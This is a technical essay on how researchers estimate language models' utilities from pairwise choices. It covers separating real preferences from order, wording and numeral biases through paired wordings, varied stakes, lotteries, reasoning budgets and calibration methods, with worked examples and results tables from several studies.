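Xu and colleagues studied judgments of quality, so extending their result to values is an inference. The proof is easier to extend than the remedies, because it uses only the form of the equation and applies whenever each outcome has its own Bradley-Terry utility and a fixed wording.

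The researchers knew which statements about the Moon were true, but no comparable set of trusted labels exists for what a model "really" prefers. A model's statements about its own preferences can't serve as labels, because GPT-4o's statements may contradict the preferences its choices appear to show. An analyst could test a correction on pairs with an apparently obvious answer, such as $10,000 over $1,000, with the smaller amount worded more vividly. But calling that answer correct assumes something about the model's values, and a correction that works for money might not work for human lives.

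Another approach is to limit what can contribute to utility. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 medical dilemmas with two recommendations each. They labelled each recommendation as promoting, violating or neutral towards four values, including patient autonomy and justice, and modelled the log-odds of each choice as a weighted sum of the differences in these labels. Because this model has four weights instead of a separate utility for every recommendation, an added coefficient for wording would be identifiable unless the differences in wording matched a weighted sum of the differences in the labels.

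This design depends on having the right values and labels. Any other factor that affects the model's choices could bias the wording coefficient if it varies with the wording. The labels were partly a matter of judgment. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed with one another 59% of the time and with the original labels 70% of the time, although most disagreements were about whether a value was involved.

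### When do two wordings describe the same outcome?

Paired wordings can help measure values only if both describe the same outcome. The choices can't establish whether they do, so somebody has to decide that before fitting the utilities.

Researchers often decide for themselves whether two wordings present the same choice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of how models advise people on risky decisions, two authors checked that each rewritten scenario kept the same facts, numbers and decision. Describing outcomes as losses instead of gains still changed the advice, raising the study's measure of risk-taking by 0.535 when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, but by only 0.109 when it was 80%. A single coefficient for wording may therefore be too simple.

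*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter procedure. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and the study excluded a rewrite if either of two judges doubted that it had the same meaning or kept the same constraints. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in behaviour on the remaining 262 prompts. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a voting problem that it treats as logically equivalent. The models chose option B 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. The two studies differed in both their tasks and their standards of equivalence. A strict check tends to keep rewrites that change little, so the choice of standard can affect how large a default the researcher finds.

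A third possibility, proposed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is to have the decision maker consider both descriptions and decide whether their differences justify different choices. Fisher (2023) objects in *Description invariance* that someone may interpret a description differently when it stands next to another. A language model may likewise call two wordings equivalent when it sees them together, even though it inferred different facts from each one alone.

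Fisher gives the example of a basketball player who made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. People rate him higher when they read that he "made 40%" than when they read that he "missed 60%". Some may take these to mean at least 40% and at least 60%, in which case the two descriptions don't report the same performance. Even if readers take the numbers as exact, the choice of words can convey information. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, argue that people are more likely to mention a research team's success rate when the team is generally impressive, so a listener who hears about successes instead of failures can reasonably infer that the team is more likely to be impressive.

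Wordings can also differ in how much they leave out. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one option is described as "200 people will be saved". *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that this omits what happens to the other 400, and that adding this information radically changes the effect of the wording. Language models respond to similar wordings. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), two models had gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the lives-saved and lives-lost descriptions. If a model infers different facts from the two descriptions, paired wording would count a reasonable response to those facts as a default.

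A similar dispute concerns the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. One critic argued that news of someone being saved from an illness also implies that the person was ill, which is more surprising in some countries than in others. For example, a malaria case in the United States might suggest an outbreak. When the critic reworded the question to make clear that the model was choosing which of two outcomes would happen, the gaps between countries became much smaller for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Mazeika replied that the original outcomes mentioned only terminal illness, which occurs everywhere.

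Fisher recommends that experimenters test how people interpret each description before concluding that wording alone changed their judgment. One could show a language model each wording separately and ask it factual questions about the outcome. The river example would probably fail this test, because only the vivid version mentions that children swim there. A better plain version would be "A polluted river becomes clean, and children swim in it."

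## Does changing what is at stake separate the two terms?

A researcher can change how much of an outcome is on offer instead of rewording it. A model that values trees should choose 10,000 trees over 6,000 more readily than 7,000 over 6,000, whereas a tendency to choose the first option has no obvious reason to depend on the number of trees. If the default term stays constant, any change in the log-odds as the stakes change must come from the utilities.

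### A worked regression

The numbers in this example are invented. A model chooses between two tree-planting schemes, and x is the number of trees in the first-listed scheme minus the number in the second, in thousands.

| x | Probability of the first scheme | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 35.4% | −0.6 |
| −2 | 64.6% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 81.8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 93.1% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 3.4 |

The straight line that fits these points best is

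log-odds of the first scheme = 1.5 + 0.5x

The slope, 0.5, is the utility of another thousand trees. The intercept, 1.5, is the log-odds when both schemes plant the same number. The utilities are then equal, so the intercept is the default. Dividing the intercept by the slope converts the default to trees, and the model is equally likely to choose either scheme when the first plants 3,000 fewer.

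The researcher can separate the slope from the default without reversing the order. A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, the slope and the default, and a second pair with a different x gives another equation with the same two unknowns. With more pairs, the researcher can also test whether a straight line fits. The method assumes that the default doesn't change with x and that the researcher has chosen the right shape for the utility curve.

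The intercept equals the default only if the two options have equal utility when x is zero. If the second option is the recovery of a polluted river, the intercept is the default minus the river's utility, and the two again can't be separated. The slope's meaning doesn't change. A researcher could also vary the number of rivers. If each extra river adds 2 to the log-odds of its option and each extra thousand trees adds 0.5 to the log-odds of theirs, then one more river is worth 4,000 more trees, whatever the default is, as long as it is constant.

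### Portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster applied this design to financial assets. They asked a model to choose an annual portfolio and answer with a single token, "A" or "B". The prompt gave each asset's expected return, from 2% to 18%, and the standard deviation of its returns, from 10% to 55%.

They assume that an asset's utility is μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of μ, and β measures risk aversion. A positive β means that the model will give up some return to avoid risk. With b for the order effect, the equation is

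log-odds of A over B = b + κ(μ_A − μ_B) − κβ(R_A − R_B)

where κ (kappa) converts utility into log-odds. A regression gives one slope for return and one for risk. Dividing the risk slope by the return slope and changing the sign gives β. The ratio doesn't depend on κ or on the sampling temperature, because both multiply the two slopes equally.

The two slopes are identifiable only if risk and return vary separately. If every extra point of return came with the same extra R, we could estimate only their combined effect. Buchanan and Foster therefore selected 680 pairs in which the differences in return and risk were large and nearly unrelated, and left out pairs where one asset was better on both. They also presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two log-odds, which removes b before the regression. For closed models, they used 400 pairs and sampled answers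 to each one repeatedly.

All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. The closed models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives the estimates for the seven open-weight models. The last column divides the order effect by κ, which gives the extra return that would have the same effect if R stayed fixed.

| Model | κ | β | Order effect (log-odds) | Order effect (points of return) |
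|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | −0.57 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | 0.59 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest order effect in log-odds but the largest in points of return, because returns barely affect its choices. Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern.

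The differences in β can change which asset a model prefers. Suppose a safe asset has a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and a risky one has a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. R is 125 for the safe asset and 1,000 for the risky one, so the risky asset has the higher utility if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. Without an order effect, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 14B would choose the risky asset 79% of the time and Ministral would choose it 38% of the time. With its order effect, Qwen would choose the risky asset 94% of the time when that asset comes first and 49% when it comes second.

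### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether each model's choices were consistent enough to describe with a utility. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Puts all its probability on the labels offered | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two identical assets | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours an asset with higher return and lower risk | 1.00 |
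| Transitivity | Prefers x to z if it prefers x to y and y to z | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as an asset gradually improves from worse than another to better | 1.00 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same log-odds between two assets when a worse third one appears | 0.12–0.92 |

The models were consistent about risk and return. They failed mainly when a change to the menu should have made no difference.

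Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, so they almost always picked the same label when the two assets were identical. For some of them, the default at an exact tie was much larger than the intercept. The score for a pair is 2/(1 + e^g), where g is the size of the log-odds gap between the two labels. Qwen 3 14B's average score of 0.0009 implies an average gap of at least 7.6, compared with an order effect of 1.38 in the regression. For Ministral, the gap is at least 3.1, compared with 0.38. These models may have a standard answer for exact ties, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested. If so, the intercept doesn't measure it, and comparing identical options doesn't measure the default for other pairs.

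An appendix shows that the order effect matters even when the two assets differ. Across the seven open-weight models, a model chose the same slot in both orders for 14% of the pairs where one asset offered more return for more risk, and for 42% of the pairs built to have equal utility. No model did so in the 1,260 comparisons where one asset had both higher return and lower risk. These results contradict the main text's argument that the order effect has no economic consequence because it matters only when the two assets are the same.

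The order effect also varied with the assets. For Qwen 3 8B, it was 0.30 towards the first slot on the selected pairs but 0.97 towards the second on a random sample of pairs. When Buchanan and Foster sorted pairs into thirds by the difficulty of the choice, Gemma 2's average order effect differed by about 0.9 between thirds, while Llama 3.1 70B's differed by less than 0.1. A regression on pairs shown in only one order could therefore give misleading slopes as well as a misleading intercept. Showing every pair in both orders keeps the order effect from biasing the slopes, as long as reversing a pair changes only the sign of its order effect.

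On the test that adds a worse third asset, Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.12, which implies that the log-odds between the original two assets changed by at least 2.7 on average. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.92, which implies a change of at least 0.16. Dividing by κ converts these changes to at least 1.8 points of return for Gemma and at least 4.2 for Llama, so Llama's better score doesn't show that the third asset mattered less relative to the stakes.

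### Do logits reveal utility directly?

Buchanan and Foster treat logits as observed utility, although a logit gap also contains the default. Their procedure removes the order effect, fits the remaining gap to return and risk, and treats the rest as error, so it doesn't read preferences straight from the logits. On the selected pairs, the fit explained 89% to 98% of the variation for open-weight models. On the random pairs it explained only 48% to 71%, and κ was 7% to 47% higher. One possible reason is that the log-odds level off when the assets are far apart, so a straight line fitted to large differences has too shallow a slope. The risk-aversion ratio was more stable, changing by at most 12% for any model.

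β was less stable when the prompt changed. Across three prompts describing the same assets, Llama 3.1 8B's β was 0.0091, 0.0002 and 0.0058, a wider range than between models. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both alternative prompts.

The best evidence for the method comes from a test with a known answer. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated β on new pairs as 0.000087 and 0.00456. The training also penalised order effects. An earlier version trained without that penalty still favoured one label when the assets were identical (reflexivity score 0.61), but the estimate was again 0.0001. The method can therefore recover a known relation between the numbers and the logits despite some order effect. But the training target specified only how the log-odds should depend on the numbers in the prompt, so it would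 have been the same whether the model was being trained to value returns or to favour larger return figures.

What separates utility from default here is the variation between menus, together with the assumed form of the utility and of the default.

### Lotteries with known probabilities

The portfolio study assumes a formula for utility. A more flexible approach gives each possible outcome its own utility and varies the probability of getting it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies when choices between such lotteries determine the utilities. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and

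log-odds of lottery r over lottery s = sensitivity × (expected utility of r − expected utility of s)

An agent with a sensitivity of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high sensitivity nearly always takes the better lottery. Doubling every utility and halving the sensitivity would leave the choice probabilities the same, so Helzner sets the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best outcome's to 1.

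Two comparisons are enough for three outcomes: bad, middling and good. These numbers are invented:

1. A 75% chance of the good outcome against a 25% chance of it, with the bad outcome otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the log-odds of the first lottery are 2, the sensitivity is 2/0.5 = 4.
2. The middling outcome for certain against an even chance of good or bad. If the log-odds of the certain outcome are −0.4, its utility is 0.5 − 0.4/4 = 0.4.

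The first comparison alone gives no information about the middling outcome. Comparing the middling outcome with the bad one, each for certain, would give only the product of the sensitivity and the middling outcome's utility. A product of 1.6 could come from a sensitivity of 4 and a utility of 0.4, or from a sensitivity of 2 and a utility of 0.8. Helzner proves that varied lotteries solve this problem. The choice probabilities determine both the sensitivity and every utility if the differences between the lotteries' probabilities point in K − 1 independent directions, where K is the number of outcomes, and a chain of comparisons connects the lotteries.

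Choices under unknown probabilities reveal much less, because the analyst must also infer what the agent believes. Suppose an option leads either to the middling outcome or to the bad one, which has utility 0. The option's expected utility is 0.4 whether the agent assigns the middling outcome a utility of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, or a utility of 0.5 and a probability of 80%. A change in beliefs can thus offset a change in utilities and leave the choices almost the same.

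### Identifiable but imprecise

Helzner's simulations show that a quantity can be identifiable and still hard to estimate. He generated 100 sets of choices from agents with known utilities and compared two designs. One had 50 choices with unknown probabilities, and the other replaced 25 of these with choices between known lotteries. He analyzed both with a Bayesian fit, which gives each quantity a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability.

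The known lotteries made the utilities identifiable in principle, but their credible intervals narrowed by only about 0.8%, and the typical error didn't change detectably. The sensitivity estimate didn't become detectably more accurate either, whereas doubling the number of choices with unknown probabilities from 25 to 50 reduced its error by 27%.

More data and better lotteries can reduce this kind of imprecision. A language model can answer thousands of questions, not just twenty-five, and Helzner didn't select the lotteries to be as informative as possible. He suggests comparing an intermediate outcome with a mixture of the extremes, as in the second comparison above.

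They can't correct for a default that the model leaves out, and Helzner's choice rule has no default term. Suppose the first slot adds 1 to the log-odds in the invented example, and the first-named lottery always comes first. The log-odds become 3 and 0.6. Helzner's equation then gives a sensitivity of 6 and a utility of 0.6 for the middling outcome, which now appears better than the even gamble instead of worse.

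An analyst could add a constant for the first slot. That makes three unknowns, so the example needs a third comparison, such as the first pair in reverse order. In general, the lotteries must vary enough that no combination of probability differences equals the same constant in every comparison. A pull towards a particular outcome is harder to remove, because if it grows in proportion to the outcome's probability, it has exactly the same effect as a higher utility for that outcome.

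Helzner tested the version of the method with known probabilities only on simulated choices, and used the version with unknown probabilities for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose between insurance claims or between gambles on urns, and each problem appeared in three arrangements to balance position. Balancing prevents an order effect from favouring particular options, but the resulting inconsistency would still lower the estimated sensitivity. The beliefs weren't identifiable in these experiments because they had 64 free parameters for the claims and 96 for the gambles, while the 30 options in each task supplied at most 29 independent differences in expected utility.

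### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Many of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* have no natural unit such as dollars or probabilities, so Ajayi and colleagues varied each of these on a ladder of seven tiers, with the original outcome at tier 4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less attractive versions and three more attractive ones by changing a single property. They instructed it to change quality or severity rather than quantity, for example by describing a better generator instead of more generators. GPT-5.5 checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 passed.

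The researchers then compared every tier with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. Each comparison had 20 trials at temperature 0, half in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing the seven tiers' win rates against one statement. They called a curve monotone if the win rate never fell from one tier to the next.

Six models were tested with reasoning off and on. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant rising trend.

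| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Rising trend, off | Rising trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

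With reasoning on, monotone curves became more common in five of the six models, but significant rising trends became less common in all six. Flat curves could explain both changes, because they count as monotone but don't show a rising trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest monotonicity score with reasoning on and the smallest share of rising trends, and its average curves were notably flat.

A curve may be flat because the property doesn't affect the model's utilities, or because the model prefers one side so strongly that the win rate is stuck at 0% or 100%. It may also be flat because the order effect outweighs the utility difference. In that case, if the model always gives its most likely answer, each side wins exactly half the trials at every tier. A model that chose only by slot would score 100% for monotonicity.

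Suppose instead that the utility difference rises from −3 to 3 in steps of 1 and the order effect is 1.5. At temperature 0, the win rates would be 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The rise shows that the choices respond to the tier, but most of the steps in utility don't change the win rate. Win rates at a higher temperature, or logits, would reveal more of these steps.

If utility rises at every tier, no constant default can make the curve fall. A reliable reversal therefore means that utility fell, that the default changed between tiers, or that the comparison statement changed how the model valued the tier. In direct comparisons between two tiers, the models followed the intended order and chose the higher tier 91% to 99% of the time. If each tier had one utility and the default were constant, the higher tier should also be chosen at least as often as the lower one against every outside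 statement.

One stray answer can make a curve fail, so not every failure is a reliable reversal. The pre-trained GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, with 10.1% of its curves monotone. An appendix attributes this to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but the study's test for a rising trend was significant in 87.4% of that model's curves. If that figure is right, small dips in mostly rising curves are a more likely explanation.

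Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a regression to each ladder, with a slope for the tier and a separate constant for each outside statement. Tier position helped predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders, though the test didn't require the slope to be positive. Each constant combines a default with the utility of the tier 4 outcome minus that of the outside statement, so it doesn't isolate the default. The tiers are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced, so the slope isn't the utility of a known amount either.

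### When the default grows with the stakes

A default that changes with the stakes enters the slope. In the first example, each extra thousand trees added 0.5 to the log-odds. Perhaps the trees contributed only 0.2, and a liking for larger numerals contributed 0.3. The equation is then

log-odds = 1.5 + (0.2 + 0.3)x

and only the sum of the two slopes is identifiable. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the larger numeral moves with its option. Adding more values of x doesn't help either if the liking grows in a straight line, as utility does.

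A bias toward larger numerals can't explain all of the portfolio results, because it would make a higher standard deviation more attractive, and every model in that study was averse to risk. But it could still distort the estimates. Suppose a model's utilities add 0.5 to the log-odds for each point of return and subtract 0.2 for each point of standard deviation, while the bias adds 0.1 per point of either. The observed slopes would be 0.6 and −0.1. It would then appear that 0.17 points of return offset an extra point of standard deviation, when the true figure is 0.4.

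Exchange rates have the same weakness. In the earlier example, a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1.15 between two goods gave an exchange rate of 10. If a tendency to choose larger numerals raised the slope to 0.75 for both goods, the same gap would give a rate of 4.6.

Ajayi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by excluding outcomes that differed only in quantity, such as sums of money. But a different sentence describes each tier, and the description of a better outcome may also be more emphatic or familiar. An item default that strengthens from tier to tier would produce a rising curve even if the utility stayed the same.

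We can test for a pull from numerals by changing the numeral while keeping the amount the same. For example, a return of 12% is also 1,200 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Rewriting both options this way may not reveal the pull, because a pull that depends on the ratio of the two numerals would stay the same. Rewriting only one option changes that ratio a hundredfold. If the model interprets both notations equally well, any resulting change in its log-odds is due to the default term.

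## Can the default be measured on its own?

Reversing the order of the options can't remove a default that stays with the same option, and varying the stakes can't remove one that grows with them. Another approach is to find a situation in which the choice depends only on the default, measure the log-odds there, and subtract them from the log-odds of the ordinary choice. A choice made with no time to think might depend only on the default.

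### Choosing under a deadline

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) models a person who has to choose before a deadline. For example, the person picks one of four QR codes and receives a euro for every black square in it. The codes have between 229 and 248 black squares, so nobody can tell at a glance which has the most. With no time, the person picks whichever code stands out or seemed promising beforehand. With unlimited time, they count the squares and take the code with the most. With limited time, they have a rough impression and sometimes choose badly.

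If the person has time t, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(u/λ(t) + α), where u is the option's utility, λ(t) is a noise term that depends on the time available, and α is the option's initial bias. For two options,

log-odds of i over j at time t = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/λ(t) + (αᵢ − αⱼ)

This has the same form as the prior-policy formula, but its default stays fixed as λ changes. When there is no time, the noise is infinite and only the default, αᵢ − αⱼ, remains.

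Suppose the log-odds of i are 1 when the person is hurried and −1 after some thought. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the default:

−1 − 1 = (uᵢ − uⱼ) × [1/λ(after thought) − 1/λ(hurried)] = −2

If thinking reduces the noise, the expression in square brackets is positive, so i has the lower utility, even though the hurried person picks it 73% of the time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define preference this way, counting an option as preferred if deliberation makes it more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is chosen more than half the time.

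The expression in brackets is also the same for every pair, so the changes show the relative sizes of the utility differences. If the log-odds for another pair rise from 0.5 to 4.5, that pair's utility difference is twice as large and favours the first option.

The size of the default is harder to determine. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the choices determine the biases up to a shared constant, but their proof uses the choice at time zero. If the hurried person has already thought a little, many defaults fit the same two answers. The table's first column gives the weight of utility in the hurried choice as a share of its weight after thought.

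| Weight of utility when hurried | Utility difference after thought (log-odds) | Default | Hurried log-odds | Log-odds after thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | −4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 80% | −10 | 9 | 1 | −1 |

Adding more pairs doesn't help, because each pair has its own utility difference and default. A single pair known to have no default would be enough. For example, if its log-odds rose from 1 to 2, the weight when hurried would be 50%.

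A third deadline makes the model testable. The change in log-odds between the first two deadlines, divided by the change between the first and the third, should be the same for every pair. But a default that faded in step with the noise would pass this test and still distort the estimated utility differences.

### When deliberation works like a switch

The economists Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) propose a different account of deliberation in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*. With some probability, a careful system decides and always picks the better option. Otherwise, an intuitive system picks at random, using a fixed weight for each option.

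Suppose thinking raises the careful system's share of decisions from 0% to 50%. If intuition picks the better option half the time, the probability of choosing that option rises from 50% to 75%, and its log-odds rise by 1.10. If intuition picks it only 10% of the time, the probability rises from 10% to 55%, and the log-odds rise by 2.40. Under the noise model, the second preference would count as more than twice as strong as the first. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, the careful system only ranks the options, so its preferences have no strength to measure. In both models, the option that gains from deliberation is the better one.

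Masatlioglu and Vu can also recover the ranking without varying the time, but they need menus of three as well as pairs. In one of their examples, the best option wins only 40% of its pairwise choices, because intuition gives it a weight of 0.1 and each of its rivals 0.3. Its odds against a rival are 0.67 in a pair and rise to 0.92 when a third option is added, because the third option takes some of the intuitive system's choices but none of the careful system's.

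Applying this to language models would be risky. Adding a clearly worse asset can change a model's log-odds between two other assets, and nothing suggests that a careful system causes the change.

### Reasoning length in place of time

The amount of reasoning a language model writes before it answers might substitute for deliberation time. This works only if the model can answer with almost no reasoning and if extra reasoning changes only the noise. Sampling temperature can't substitute for time, because it divides the default as well as the utilities.

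An answer without written reasoning is still not a choice at time zero. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested responded to both risk and return when they had to answer with a single token, so their immediate answers already reflected some of the utility difference, as in the lower rows of the table above.

Many models also reason when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to answer mathematics questions without showing any working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions in a harder set. Asking it to reason step by step seemed to add only 2.7 percentage points to its accuracy, but the gain was 16.0 points when the researchers wrote the opening of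 the direct answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

The same device should work for a choice between "A" and "B", but only if the developer lets users turn reasoning off. Ariel and colleagues note that three leading developers no longer allow this for their flagship models. Even a one-letter answer may follow hidden reasoning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*) found that four of ten models generated between 156 and 512 hidden tokens per answer with reasoning disabled.

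The requirement that only the noise changes also looks doubtful. Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment on four small models, asking them to explain their reasoning before choosing. In the table, κ converts utility into log-odds. If only the noise changes, κ should rise as noise falls, while the order effect and the risk aversion β should stay the same. The last column shows the result of applying the deadline method to their estimates. It is the change in the risk slope divided by the change in the return slope, with the sign reversed.

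| Model | Order effect, without → with reasoning | κ, without → with | β, without → with | β from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 → 2.63 | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.0039 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 → 1.52 | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.0030 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 2.13 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 → −1.14 | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.0047 |

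κ rose in all four models, as expected. But the order effect grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth, so this default clearly didn't stay fixed. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in two. For Llama, the change was large enough to reverse its preference between the safe and risky assets in the earlier example, where the dividing line is a β of about 0.0057.

For three of the models, it is possible that the immediate answers contained a default tied to the numbers in the prompt and that the last column removes it. For Gemma 2, however, a β of 0.055 would mean that the model's utility falls as the return rises above about 9%, which is hard to believe. Reasoning barely changed Gemma's κ, so the method divides by a number close to zero. Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning, and the uncertainty may be large.

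Other experiments suggest that reasoning affects more than the amount of noise in models' choices. In a study of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), written reasoning made models' preferences stronger and more consistent across prompts when they compared two options directly. Either less noise or a stronger default would explain both findings. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fitted a behavioural model to a task in which gpt-oss-20b gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. More reasoning made gpt-oss-20b's choices follow its beliefs more closely, as less noise would, but it also improved its memory of the evidence. In a choice between outcomes, better use of the facts could change the utilities.

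Comparisons of a model with reasoning on and off often change the prompt as well. In their ladder experiments, Ajayi and colleagues told the model to answer with only "A" or "B" in one prompt and to take its time in the other. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", avoids this by keeping the model and prompt template the same and stopping the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, from 64 to 2,048. Requesting a length is less reliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024.

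With fixed budgets, an analyst could run the three-deadline test on real preferences. The analyst could also check the method on pairs of wordings that describe the same outcome. The two wordings are assumed to have equal utility, so any change in their order-corrected log-odds as the budget grows would mean that the item default had changed.

### Prompts without content

Instead of taking away the time to think, an analyst can take away the content. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the question with "N/A", an empty string or a marker for a missing word, and records the probability of each answer. As *RBCorr* (2026) explains, the method then divides the probabilities for real questions by the average content-free ones. For two answers, this is the same as subtracting log-odds:

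corrected log-odds = log-odds with content − log-odds without content

Suppose a model picks a river's recovery over planting trees 95.3% of the time when the river comes first, and picks the first slot 88.1% of the time when "N/A" replaces both outcomes. The log-odds are 3 and 2, so subtracting the second from the first gives an estimated utility difference of 1.

Correcting for a default measured with a content-free prompt works only if the default is the same with and without content. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Qwen 3 14B's pull towards one label was at least 6.2 stronger in log-odds for identical assets than for different ones. If "N/A" against "N/A" produced the same response as two identical assets, the correction would be wrong by at least that much. The models in Yin and colleagues' study favoured the first slot for attractive colours and mostly the second for unattractive ones,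 so a single content-free prompt couldn't describe their defaults either.

The content-free text may not be neutral either. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that if one of the possible answers is "neutral" or "non-hate", that answer is a sensible response to "N/A", and the correction would penalise it. The labels "A" and "B" avoid this problem because they have no meaning of their own.

PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the content and reorders the options in a few questions to estimate the model's bias toward each position. It then removes that bias from the model's answers to the rest. This assumes that the bias is the same from one question to the next. Correcting a whole study with a few reversed pairs makes a similar assumption.

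In a later study, Wang and colleagues had models rate texts on a numbered scale and then reversed the numbering, so that 5 meant "very negative" instead of "very positive". The reversal changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings from ten leading models, and neither contextual calibration nor PriDe reduced the problem. Rating texts isn't the same as choosing between outcomes, though, and a habit of treating high numbers as good may be harder to remove than a tendency to favour a slot.

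A more basic limit is that subtracting a default reveals a preference only if the log-odds vary with the options. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, for a choice between two labels, contextual calibration and four related methods all move the cutoff between the labels and differ only in where they put it. In nine of the study's conditions, the log-odds carried no information about the question apart from a constant shift. In eight of those nine, none of the methods could fix the problem.

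For pairwise choices, content-free prompts add little to order reversal. Both measure the pull towards a slot, but reversal does so with the real options in place. Neither measures an item default. For example, replacing the river with "N/A" removes its vivid wording along with its utility.

An analyst could instead keep the two descriptions and remove the question about which is better. If the model still tends to choose the river, the wording of that description might be the cause. However, a model given two outcomes and a space for an answer may respond as if asked which it prefers, and the measured default would then include part of the utility difference.

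### Subtracting a base model

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. Since its answers depend heavily on what is common in text, one could treat its log-odds as the default and subtract them from the assistant's. If each model's log-odds are the sum of a utility difference and a default, the result is

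assistant's log-odds − base model's log-odds = change in utility difference + change in default

Subtracting the base model's log-odds from the assistant's gives the assistant's utility difference only if the base model has no utility difference of its own and further training leaves the default unchanged. Both assumptions are questionable. Suppose the base model's log-odds for the river are 2, of which 1.5 come from familiar wording and 0.5 from the many writers who value clean rivers. If the assistant's log-odds are 3 and its default is still 1.5, its utility difference is 1.5, but subtraction gives only 1. If training has made the assistant more likely to choose vividly worded options, that effect remains after subtraction and looks like utility.

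Like Beigi and colleagues' method, the subtraction measures how training changed the choice, so it would cancel out any value that the assistant inherited unchanged from its base model.

A narrower version uses the base model only to measure how familiar each description is, by taking the log-probability of its text. We can't subtract these log-probabilities directly from the choice log-odds, because they depend on length. If each token has an average log-probability of −3, a description of 20 tokens scores −60 and one of 10 tokens scores −30, a gap that would overwhelm any realistic utility difference. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with a similar problem in classification by averaging over the tokens of each label before applying a content-free correction.

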